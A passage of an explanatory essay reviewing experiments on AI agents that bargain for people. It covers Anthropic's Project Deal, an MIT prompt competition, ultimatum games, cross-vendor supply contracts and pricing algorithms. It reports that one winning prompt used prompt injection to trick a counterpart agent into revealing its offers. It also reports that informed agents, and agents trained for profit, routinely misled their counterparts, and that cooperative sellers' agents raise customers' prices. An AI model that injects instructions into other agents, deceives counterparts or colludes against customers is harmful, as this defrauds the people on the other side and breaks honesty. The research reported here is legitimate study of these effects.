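Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also easily be due to chance.

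Whether to adjust for asking prices depends on what counts as hard bargaining. Naming a high price is a hard tactic, and it worked in the experiments by Bergemann and colleagues. If the aggressive sellers' goods were no better than other sellers' goods, their high asking prices may have earned them the whole $6, and adjusting for those prices hides the tactic's effect. If their goods were better, the $6 reflects that difference in quality. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because participants chose their own instructions, but it does suggest that telling an agent to be aggressive added little beyond the effect of the asking price.

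Anthropic tested instructions more directly in a second market. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to swap the book for another. Colliander counts 201 participants. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) explains that each participant also ranked ten books so the company could score how well the agent had served them. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

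Agents with ruthless instructions did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Colliander. On a list of ten books scored evenly from 0 to 1, moving up one place is worth 0.11, so 0.02 would be about a fifth of a place. The gain probably comes from simulated trades rather than from books that people took home, because Anthropic's summary mentions changed instructions only in the re-runs, though Colliander's account could be taken to mean that half of the employees had a ruthless agent in the live market.

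To measure how ruthlessness affects total welfare, one has to compare the average scores in an all-cooperative market, a mixed market and an all-ruthless one. The gap between the two groups in a mixed market is not enough. Suppose that agents score 0.60 on average when all of them cooperate. In a mixed market, the ruthless agents might score 0.61 and the cooperative ones 0.59, which would only move gains from one group to the other. With the same gap of 0.02, they might instead score 0.56 and 0.54, and everybody would have done better if nobody had been ruthless.

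### What a better model added

Project Deal ran four markets side by side with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Nobody knew how the markets differed until the end.

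Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could estimate how each model affected the price of the same item. A seller with Opus received $2.68 more than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less than a buyer with Haiku. The median item cost $12, so these differences are substantial. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

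The book market showed the same pattern. According to Colliander, upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus gained roughly 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1, about six times as much as ruthless instructions did.

Project Deal is nevertheless weaker evidence against instructions having an effect than these averages suggest. A statistically insignificant result may mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The table gives Anthropic's estimates with 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals follow from the published estimates and significance levels, assuming normally distributed errors.

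| Change | Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller asks for aggression | Price received | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Seller has Opus instead of Haiku | Price received | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Buyer asks for aggression | Price paid | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Buyer has Opus instead of Haiku | Price paid | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Seller asks for aggression | Chance of a sale | +5.2 points | −7.7 to +18.1 points |
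| Seller has Opus instead of Haiku | Chance of a sale | +6.6 points | −0.2 to +13.5 points |

Aggressive instructions might therefore have saved buyers as much as $3.30 per item, which is more than the estimated saving from Opus. The intervals are wide partly because Anthropic could only compare aggressive participants with other people, who had different things to sell. It could compare the same person with and without Opus, because it assigned models at random. The book market is better evidence on the effect of instructions, because Anthropic changed them itself and repeated the trades many times.

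Haiku agents probably did worse because a smaller model bargains less well. Nobody told them to be kinder, so their losses are not evidence about niceness. The results still bear on the theory that a hard seller who holds out too long loses sales, because Opus sellers got higher prices and, if anything, sold more often. The sale of a lab-grown ruby suggests how they did it. Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid the price up to $65, whereas Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer bring it down to $35. Opus opened higher and had rival bidders, neither of which requires being stubborn at the end of the negotiation.

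Participants did not notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could explain. People who lose money through a weaker agent may see no reason to complain or switch.

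### Warm agents close more deals and keep less of each

The largest experiment on instructions is a competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). It was modeled on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which experts submitted strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod played them against each other. Vaccaro and colleagues recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Every prompt bargained against every other, so no result depended on a lucky draw of opponents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so differences between them came from the prompts.

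The agents conducted about 120,000 negotiations across three scenarios. In one, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair. In the other two, a landlord and tenant or a recruiter and job candidate had several terms to settle and could gain by trading concessions. The organizers told every agent that it could walk away.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, sympathy and understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant assertiveness, competitive tactics and a focus on one's own interest. One of the researchers rated some of the prompts by hand as a check. A prompt could score high on both traits, for example by telling the agent to be gracious and never to go above $60. The researchers then estimated how each score related to results while holding the other constant.

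Warm agents reached agreement more often in all types of negotiation. When several terms were negotiable, they also earned more points for themselves and created more total value, because they avoided impasses. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones and did not create significantly more value.

A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose two agents bargain over the bike, where a deal is worth $60 in total. The cold agent gets $33 for its principal per deal but reaches a deal 60% of the time, so it averages $19.80. The warm agent gets $27 per deal but reaches one 80% of the time, so it averages $21.60. If both reached a deal 99% of the time, the cold agent would average about $32.70 and the warm one about $26.70.

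Whether warmth helps an agent therefore depends on how often negotiations fail. They failed often in the competition, where even the prompt that did best across all the measures reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates. But agents in Liang and Xu's experiments nearly always agreed. Warmth could prevent few impasses between agents like those, so a warm agent would probably lose more from worse terms than it gained from extra deals.

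Warmth may reduce what an agent gains per deal by less than it appears, however. Warm agents settle with more counterparts, including tougher ones who leave them less. When a cold agent fails to reach a deal with one of these tougher counterparts, it gets nothing, but the comparison includes only completed deals. So part of the difference may come from which counterparts warm agents settle with, rather than how much they concede to any particular one.

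In theory, concessions alone can produce more deals at worse prices. As in the take-it-or-leave-it example, a seller's agent that asks for less sells more often, even if its manner is cold. Warm agents in the competition thanked their counterparts more and phrased offers more as possibilities than as demands, but their prompts may also have encouraged concessions. A single warmth score cannot separate the effect of friendly wording from the effect of concessions. Separating them would require an experiment that holds the offers fixed and changes only the wording around them.

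Dominant agents, by contrast, earned more from each completed deal but created less value together with their counterparts. Dominance had no significant effect on how often they reached a deal. Their toughness seems to have lost value mainly within the deals they made, as theory predicts when agents press for every term instead of giving up terms they value less for terms they value more. The researchers found no sign that warmth and dominance interfered with each other, so a prompt that combined a friendly manner with firm demands could bring some of the benefits of both.

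Vaccaro and colleagues see their results as support for Axelrod's finding that "nice" strategies did best, but the parallel is loose. Axelrod called a strategy nice if it never cheated first, and such strategies did well because the same players met again and could return the treatment they had received. The MIT agents met for single negotiations and had no memory of earlier ones, so friendliness could help them only within the current negotiation.

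The study has since grown to more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's article on the published version. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the study's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on June 8, 2026. According to Colliander, MIT Sloan says warm and empathetic agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. This fits the 2025 results on how often agents closed deals, how satisfied counterparts were, and how many points agents earned when several terms were open. It does not fit the 2025 results for completed deals alone, in which warm agents did worse. The 2025 version also did not report that warm agents earned more overall from haggling over the chair, the scenario most like the bike.

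These are all correlations. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways, for instance because they had studied negotiation. The round-robin rules out luck with opponents as an explanation, but not these other differences between prompts.

### Agents told to be greedy

A simpler experiment shows more clearly how far a model follows such instructions. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. In this version, the proposer could try again after a refusal, but both players got nothing if five offers failed. The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and ran all nine pairings on six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, for 2,700 games in total. In most games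 they also asked the models to reason before acting, sometimes about what the other player wanted.

If both players cared only about money, the proposer would get nearly the whole $10. The responder should accept any positive amount on the fifth offer, and waiting costs nothing in this game, so the proposer can hold out until then. Greedy proposers actually averaged 60% to 64% of the money.

This effect is real but still far from what the theory of self-interested players predicts. In the bike sale, getting 60% to 64% of the surplus instead of half would be worth an extra $6 to $8.40. Yadav and colleagues also judged the effect too mild by human standards, since they expected a greedy person to claim at least 70%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 70% applied to opening proposals and the 60% to 64% to final splits, after any concessions. But greedy agents' opening proposals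 also strayed further from their benchmark than fair agents' did.

In the paper's corrected analysis, the models nearly always chose the kind of strategy they were asked for but carried it out in moderation. Each agent had to pick a strategy from a list, and greedy proposers picked a greedy one for their opening offer in 896 of 899 games. Selfless proposers picked a generous one in 740 of 899. An earlier version of the paper had reported that greedy proposers came closer to human behavior when they departed from their instructions, but in October 2026 the researchers traced that finding to errors in their code and withdrew it.

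Two greedy agents also lost some of the money, because they reached a deal in 93.7% of games, while two fair agents always did. The average loss was about 63 cents of every $10, which is small, as one would expect when there is always something to gain from agreeing.

Yadav and colleagues also ran a small check on newer models, with ten games per condition. When two GPT-5.2 agents were both told to be greedy, the proposer got 47% to 48% of the money. Claude Opus 4.8, told to be greedy, took half against a fair or greedy responder, but 89% to 90% against a selfless one.

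The researchers treat the even splits as a failure to act greedily, but the contrast in Opus 4.8's results suggests another reading. Agents could not see each other's private reasoning or strategies. If they could not see each other's instructions either, a proposer could not tailor its first offer to the responder's character. In that case, the difference must have arisen in later rounds, after fair and greedy responders refused a bad offer and selfless ones accepted it. On this reading, Opus 4.8 was as greedy as its counterpart allowed, which is what bargaining theory predicts. The selfless instruction would also have cost the responder's principal about $4, since a selfless responder would have got about $1 out of $10 and a fair one got $5.

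Extreme generosity created a different problem for GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap model. When selfless proposers faced fair or greedy responders, in some cases only 30% of games ended in a deal. A responder told to be fair may refuse an overly generous offer because it isn't an even split. But a greedy responder has no reason to refuse one, so the model's limited capability probably played a part.

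### Why did ruthless instructions gain so little?

Low stakes may help explain the small effects in Anthropic's markets, where the goods were mostly cheap and participants were spending money their employer had given them. There was still money for a harder agent to capture, since buyers and sellers with Opus gained more than $2 per item in the same market. But low stakes may have influenced the minimum prices that sellers set. Someone who mainly wants to clear out a closet has little reason to set a high minimum, and an agent with a low minimum can sell cheaply without disobeying the seller.

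In theory, a hard agent should gain most when its counterparts are soft, so if most participants had asked for kind agents, the few aggressive agents should have done particularly well. The friendly atmosphere among coworkers could therefore explain the result only if it also softened the aggressive participants, for example if "negotiate hard" from a colleague meant little more than asking for a modest discount.

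Alignment tuning may limit how hard an agent will bargain, regardless of its prompt. One negotiation over the folding bike is consistent with this. The buyer's agent had publicly announced a budget of up to $100 for a bike. A seller's agent that cared only about money might have asked for close to that. This one, also running on Opus, asked for around $75 and said it was open to discussion. The buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. Neither agent tried very hard to exploit what it knew, though $100 may never have been realistic for a ten-year-old bike that needed repairs.

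Anthropic doubts that its agents were simply bad at following instructions. The buyer in this sale had asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. But an agent can adopt a voice without going against its training, whereas refusing a reasonable compromise goes against what a cooperative model has learned to do. The ultimatum games support this distinction to some extent, since greedy agents readily chose the greedy strategy but then claimed less than the researchers expected. Yadav and colleagues suspect that cooperative tuning made the agents more moderate, but they did not compare the tuned models with untuned versions, so the moderation could also come from the human writing the models were trained on.

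If tuning does soften every agent to a similar degree, the effect on prices may be hard to see, because under the weighted formula two agents with equal concern for each other reach the same price as two selfish ones. All the agents in Anthropic's markets were versions of Claude. A ruthless prompt might matter more against another vendor's agent that compromises under different conditions.

The kind of instruction also matters. "Be aggressive" doesn't specify what the agent should do differently, so it won't teach a model to bargain well if it doesn't already know how. The best prompts in the MIT competition gave their agents a procedure. The prompt with the best combined results had the agent prepare before the talks by ranking its goals, setting a range of acceptable prices and a walk-away point, estimating the other side's priorities, and comparing several strategies. It also included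 safeguards against leaking these notes. Its agent ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 99th for value created, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied.

The prompt that claimed the most value came from someone who worked for a company that sells AI negotiation tools to large corporations. It combined prompt injection with a question made popular by the negotiation trainer Chris Voss. The agent first tricked its counterpart into revealing the offers it might make. Whenever the counterpart then proposed anything worse, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Vaccaro and colleagues found that its counterparts' satisfaction was in the bottom 4% of the competition.

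Instructions about numbers can also have large effects, as the patience settings in Liang and Xu's experiments did. Those settings changed what an agent stood to lose by waiting, whereas asking for toughness changes neither the agent's limit nor its alternatives. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed. Both findings could hold if Imas, Lee and Misra's participants gave their agents more substantive instructions, but Anthropic's test may also have been too small to detect an effect.

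Finally, bargaining was often not the main obstacle. Anthropic found that the book market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their participants, not because they traded badly. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books matched its participant's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A ruthless agent that has the wrong preference will only push harder for the wrong book. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and telling it to haggle harder could at best have lowered the price.

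## Does it matter whose model bargains for you?

In Project Deal, people got better prices with a larger model than with a smaller one, but both models came from Anthropic. Different vendors' leading models also bargain differently, which matters to someone choosing between vendors. In the most thorough experiment so far, the best choice of flagship model won 18 to 32 percentage points more of the surplus than the worst choice did against the same counterpart. That would be $11 to $19 in the bike sale. It is much less clear that the vendors' decisions about how nice a model should be caused those gaps.

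### A supply contract with a known solution

Liang and Xu gave their agents a standard problem from supply-chain economics. A manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit, and a shop sells it for $60. The shop knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely. The shop and the manufacturer take turns proposing contracts that state a quantity and a total payment. If they have not agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing.

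The quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment determines how the two sides split it. At these prices, the shop should order exactly what it expects to sell. The best contract creates a surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. Both figures are less than the full $30 margin on every unit ordered, because actual demand varies and some stock may go unsold.

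The prompts explained all of this to the agents but gave them no strategy. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could gain by departing from. They built it on earlier work by Feng, Lai and Lu. By that standard the agents were slow to settle but good at finding the surplus, realizing 95.4% of it on average. Nearly two-thirds of the shortfall came from agreeing on the wrong quantity, about a quarter from failed negotiations, and the rest from contracts that lost money for one side. In this game, then, the choice of model mainly affected who got the money.

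### What a buyer's share of 70% can mean

In self-play, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The share varied widely among Alibaba's models. The buyer got 53% with the older Qwen2.5-14B and 91% with the flagship, Qwen3-Max. Across OpenAI's three models, the share ranged only from 38% to 42%.

Qwen3-Max plays both buyer and seller, so the 91% could mean that it is a tough buyer, a soft seller, or both. The only way to tell is to test it against other models.

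Liang and Xu had the three vendors' flagships bargain against each other in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in a deal. These results and the self-play results together give the buyer's share for every pairing.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro buys | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max buys | 59% | 61% | 91% |

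Qwen3-Max gets the largest share of any buyer from all three sellers, and it leaves the most to all three buyers when it sells. The buyer's 91% share when Qwen3-Max plays itself therefore reflects both a tough buyer and a soft seller. GPT-5.2 is the weakest buyer against every seller, but it sells about as well as Gemini-3-Pro or slightly better.

General niceness would not produce this pattern, because an agent that gave weight to its counterpart's gain should concede more in both roles, and none of these models consistently conceded more than another in both. Tuning could still explain the pattern if it taught a model to treat the roles differently, for instance by making it eager to please customers.

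The agents' private reasoning suggests a more mundane explanation. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its costs, regardless of how much the shop could afford to pay. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, and GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering its costs. Lack of skill probably contributed too. When Qwen3-Max sold to another vendor's model, the pair realized only 92% to 94% of the available surplus, compared with about 98% or more in the other cross-vendor pairings.

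Liang and Xu compare vendors by swapping their models' buyer and seller roles. Gemini-3-Pro got 79% when buying from Qwen3-Max, 18 points more than the 61% Qwen3-Max got when buying from Gemini-3-Pro. By the same measure, Gemini-3-Pro beat GPT-5.2 by 11 points, and GPT-5.2 beat Qwen3-Max by 7. In direct contests, Gemini-3-Pro was the hardest bargainer of the three overall and Qwen3-Max the softest.

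But a swap changes both agents, and a principal can usually choose only her own. The table is a better guide to that choice, and it shows larger differences. Against a seller that uses GPT-5.2, a buyer would get 21 points more with Qwen3-Max than with GPT-5.2. The table also qualifies Liang and Xu's conclusion that Gemini-3-Pro was the strongest buyer across vendors. They averaged each model's results against the other two, so Gemini-3-Pro's average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the softest seller, and Qwen3-Max's does not.

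A persuasive or polite manner does not explain the differences between vendors. When Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers, without messages, the same broad pattern appeared in self-play. It also appeared when they removed mentions of patience from the prompts.

### Patience compared with vendor

Prompted patience, the model's capability tier, the level of demand, and which side made the first offer together explained only 15% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. The calculation did not include the vendor, so it does not show that patience matters more than the vendor.

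More direct comparisons suggest that patience matters about as much as the choice of model. Across all nine models in self-play, the buyer got 52% when both agents were patient, meaning a deal kept 90% of its value with each further round. When only the buyer's agent was told that a deal would keep just 40% of its value each round, the buyer's share fell to 40%. When only the seller's agent was told this, the buyer's share rose to 71%. Changing one side's patience moved the split by 11 to 19 points, roughly as much as choosing a different flagship model.

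Perfectly rational bargainers would have reacted far more strongly to which side was impatient. In the equilibrium, the buyer gets about 13% when it is impatient and 91% when the seller is. All nine models stayed closer to an even split. They may have learned a habit of fairness in training, or failed to work out how much an impatient counterpart would concede.

Liang and Xu also tested prompts that made an agent more or less patient than its principal, and more patience did not always help. When each round of delay cost the principal a tenth of the deal's value, five of the nine models did better as buyers if the prompt made them less patient than the principal. As sellers, all nine did best on average with the principal's true patience. When delay was more costly, most did better as sellers with exaggerated patience. A firm would therefore need to test the setting with its own model and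 in its own role.

### Better models and harder models

A more capable model from the same vendor usually gets a better deal for whoever it represents. In Liang and Xu's experiment, a buyer that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained 10 points against a seller using GPT-5-mini, but only 3 against one using GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 earned $931 per deal when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did better partly by holding out longer, which made its skill look like hard bargaining.

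The least capable models simply made mistakes. Of their contracts, 19.2% were loss-making, and almost all of these came from two models that do not reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini's pairs signed such contracts in 36% of their deals and Qwen2.5-14B's in 20%, compared with 3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a reasoning model in the same tier. One buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this would leave a small profit, although its expected revenue from them was only about $2,161.

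*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, recorded similar errors in consumer sales. Nine models, including GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, haggled over real products such as cars, electronics and homes. Newer models have since overtaken those three, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, the price fell by an average of 6%. Replacing the buyer's agent with a weaker model raised the price by 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller's agent instead lowered it by 7% to 14%.

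Zhu and colleagues describe this second effect as sellers earning 7% to 14% less. That figure is for revenue, and the loss of profit would be larger because the seller's costs stay the same. They found that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

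Some buyers' agents did worse when they had more money to spend. Average discounts differed by almost 9 points between the budget settings with the largest and smallest discounts. The weaker models sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after the seller's agent had asked about their budget and they had revealed it. Such excessive disclosure makes an agent nice in one of the senses defined earlier, but these agents were failing to follow an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary.

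But hardness and capability do not always go together. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, made the highest profit per sale of any seller in Zhu and colleagues' tests but lost many deals, so several others made more total profit. GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models closed many deals at thin margins. A weak model can be too stubborn or too yielding, and neither trait is evidence of how its vendor wanted it to treat other people.

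Bergemann and colleagues found that the most accommodating of their five models, when acting as a buyer, got the smallest share of the surplus and completed the fewest deals. According to bargaining theory, quick concessions should win at least some extra deals. But the study compared different models, and the accommodating one may also have been worse at judging when and how far to concede.

### Misleading the other side and still conceding

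An agent's honesty might also affect how much money it gets for its principal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested two Claude models, two GPT models and a small Qwen model in self-play. The agents bargained over groceries and other cheap goods for up to six rounds. In each round, both agents named a price at the same time, and if the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. There was always a price both could accept. The researchers varied whether each agent knew the other's reservation price.

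The side whose agent knew more got less of the surplus. The buyer got 58% to 70%, depending on the model, when only the seller's agent knew both reservation prices, and the seller got 62% to 68% when only the buyer's agent knew both. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, the bike would have sold for about $58 when the seller's agent knew that the buyer would pay $100, though a self-interested agent with that information should have held out for much more.

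Miceli-Barone and colleagues trace the result to the agents' offers. Uninformed agents often opened with prices the other side could not have accepted, because they had no information about its limit. Informed agents opened more moderately and conceded more, perhaps because the information showed that a good deal was possible. An agent that learns its counterpart's limit will therefore not necessarily exploit it, though a small Qwen model that the researchers tested separately did not show this pattern.

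The informed agents regularly misled the other side, so they were not being kind. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest overall, and a second judge from a different vendor agreed. The uninformed agents tended to believe what they heard. The informed agents still bargained softly despite their dishonesty, and their principals got less than half the surplus.

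Each model only played itself, so these results don't show whose model would win against another vendor's. They do show that a vendor's models need not favor the same role in every game. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the buyer got 38% in Liang and Xu's supply game but 49% in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' game when neither agent knew the other's limit. In that condition, the buyer got 40% with Alibaba's model, whereas three other Alibaba models all favored buyers in the supply game. A firm therefore shouldn't assume that a model that sells well in one kind of negotiation will sell well in another.

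### When several terms are open

When agents bargain over more than price, the choice of model could also affect the size of the surplus. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, built a benchmark called AgenticPay in which agents negotiate purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Besides the price, they settle terms such as lease length or delivery speed, which each side values differently. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played both buyer and seller in 160 tasks.

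The agents nearly always reached a deal; 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time. But the average deal captured only 57% to 67% of the surplus that the best contract would have created. At that rate, the two principals in the bike sale would have shared about $34 to $40 of their possible $60. For every model, less than 9% of deals were both efficient and reasonably even.

These losses are much larger than in the supply game, where quantity was the only term besides the payment and the agents had a formula for it. In AgenticPay, the agents had to discover which terms mattered most to the other side while keeping their own preferences confidential, as instructed. Bargaining theory predicts that such secrecy will prevent useful trades, so the instruction may have caused part of the loss. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the models' weak strategic reasoning, but their design cannot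 rule out secrecy as a cause. Running the same tasks with agents that are allowed to reveal which terms matter most to them would test this.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the generosity of language models with that of other traders. Groups of three traded colored chips that each player valued differently. The players were 216 people, two language models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and Bayesian agents, programs that estimate other players' values from the offers those players accept or refuse. The Bayesian agents proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves.

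GPT-4o made concessionary offers that left other players a substantial gain, and those players usually accepted. People made offers that looked fairer, but other players refused them more often. People and language models still did about equally well overall. In the version with three colors, people realized 59% of the possible gains and the language models up to 62%.

As theory predicts, GPT-4o's generosity did not put its players at a disadvantage, because everyone in the group was equally generous. Qian and colleagues never let GPT-4o trade with the Bayesian agents, so they could not measure how much it would lose to a harder bargainer. The Bayesian groups realized the largest share of the possible gains, 74% to 80%, although players often refused the agents' self-interested proposals. Hard bargaining did not reduce the total here, probably because the Bayesian agents were better at finding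 valuable trades and a refusal did not end the game.

### Changing the training and nothing else

None of these comparisons can show how much of the difference between vendors comes from alignment tuning, because the vendors' models also differ in other ways. Liang and Xu acknowledge this and note that measuring it would require varying the later stages of training while holding the underlying capability fixed. Zhu and colleagues instead compared six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that larger models got better deals in both roles. Because the models came from one family, this is fairly good evidence that capability matters by itself.

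A few experiments start from a single model and change only its training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and rewarded it for the share of the surplus it won against an untrained copy of itself. They trained some versions as buyers and others as sellers.

When the trained buyers knew the seller's limit, they lowered the price by 45% of the surplus, which would be $27 in the bike sale. When the trained sellers knew the buyer's limit, they raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 13 or 28 percentage points respectively. Both kinds of training made the agents less honest, although honesty was not part of the reward.

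When the researchers trained one model to play both roles and had it bargain with itself, prices moved in the seller's favor and more negotiations failed. With one training method, the share of the surplus the two sides realized fell from 90% to 83% when only the buyer's agent knew both limits. This is some of the most direct evidence that harder agents can reduce the total gain from trade.

The trained sellers gained partly because their opponent was weak. With the more aggressive method, the average sale price was slightly above what the goods were worth to the buyer, equivalent to $101.50 for the bike. A buyer's agent that checked its own limit would have refused such a price, so the experiment may overstate what the same training would gain against a competent buyer's agent.

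Two other studies trained models by rewarding them for the money they made. According to *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), rewarding a model for the surplus it won led to aggressive opening offers and persistent counteroffers, and reduced the excessive politeness that other researchers had found in models trained to follow instructions.

Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models in two stages. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Rewarding them for results against a fixed opponent then led to more deals but reduced their share. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from the acceptance of a bad deal. A developer could therefore unintentionally make an agent reluctant to walk away.

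These experiments show that training alone can make the same underlying model a much harder or softer bargainer. They do not measure the effect of vendors' alignment tuning, because the researchers trained the models to increase profit or imitate examples of bargaining, not to treat counterparts in a particular way. The training also taught the models about the game, so a better price could reflect more skill as well as less consideration for the other side.

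*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) isolates the effect of vendors' own tuning, but it measures how well models predict people's decisions rather than how well they bargain. It compares 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the version its developer tuned to follow instructions and match human preferences. The models predicted more than 10,000 decisions that people had made in games. In alternating-offers bargaining, the untuned model predicted better in 75 pairs and the tuned one in 4. In price negotiations, the untuned model predicted better in 25 pairs and the tuned one in 1.

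Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning shifts a model's predictions toward how people are supposed to behave. The tuned models were better at predicting decisions in the first round, before the players had any history, but worse once people had begun to reciprocate and retaliate. An agent with this bias might expect a tough counterpart to be more reasonable than it is, and so concede too early. This is speculation, because the researchers did not have the models bargain, and predicting what a person will do is a different task from deciding what to offer.

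No published experiment on two-party bargaining appears to have varied only a model's alignment tuning and measured the resulting deals. The closest equivalent is in pricing, where researchers have fine-tuned agents to follow moral principles. A bargaining experiment could tune one version of an open model to care about its counterpart and another version of the same model to care only about its principal. Both versions would then buy from and sell to the same opponents. A separate test of arithmetic and planning would show whether the tuning had also changed the model's skill. If the considerate version got less in both roles but was equally skilled, its concern for the counterpart would explain the difference.

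## What do pricing algorithms show about cooperative agents?

Cooperation between agents can harm people who take no part in the conversation. In the bike sale, both sides had an agent, and when one side conceded, the other gained. When two rival sellers' agents go easy on each other, both sellers gain and their customers pay more. Customers therefore usually do better when sellers' agents are hard on each other.

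Pricing also offers evidence from real markets, because firms have let software set prices for years. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites research on more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015.

### Two shops and their customers

Suppose two shops sell identical bikes that cost them $40 each. Ten customers a week would each pay up to $100, and they buy from whichever shop is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices match. If both shops charge $100, each sells five bikes and earns $300 a week. If one shop cuts its price to $99, it sells all ten and earns $590. The other shop then has a reason to charge $98, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to $40.

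That is the *competitive price*, which independent competition produces. The *monopoly price*, here $100, is what a single owner of both shops would charge. Any price above the competitive one is *supracompetitive*. At $70, for example, the shops together get half of the $600 weekly surplus and their customers get the other half.

Most rival products differ a little, so a shop that charges a dollar more than its rival keeps some of its customers, and the competitive price is above cost. Suppose each shop would sell 84 bikes a week if both sold at their cost of $40. For each dollar a shop adds to its price, it loses three sales a week. Two go to its rival, and the third customer doesn't buy a bike. The competitive price is then $61 and the monopoly price $82.

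Now let each shop's agent count a dollar of the rival's profit as *w* dollars of its own, as in the earlier formula for a nice bargainer. Both shops then charge

40 + 84 / (4 − 2*w*).

The price is $61 with *w* = 0, $64 with *w* = 0.25, $68 with *w* = 0.5 and $82 with *w* = 1. When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent had equal concern for each other, the effects cancelled and the price stayed at $70. When two rival sellers' agents have concern for each other, both effects push the price up, because neither agent counts what the customers lose.

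Suppose only one of the two shops has a nice agent, with *w* = 0.5. Once each agent has adjusted to the other, the nice one charges about $65 and the hard one about $62. The nice agent's shop earns $1,341 a week and the hard agent's shop earns $1,505. If both agents were hard, each shop would earn $1,323. Both shops therefore gain at their customers' expense, but the hard agent's shop gains about ten times as much.

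### High prices without an agreement

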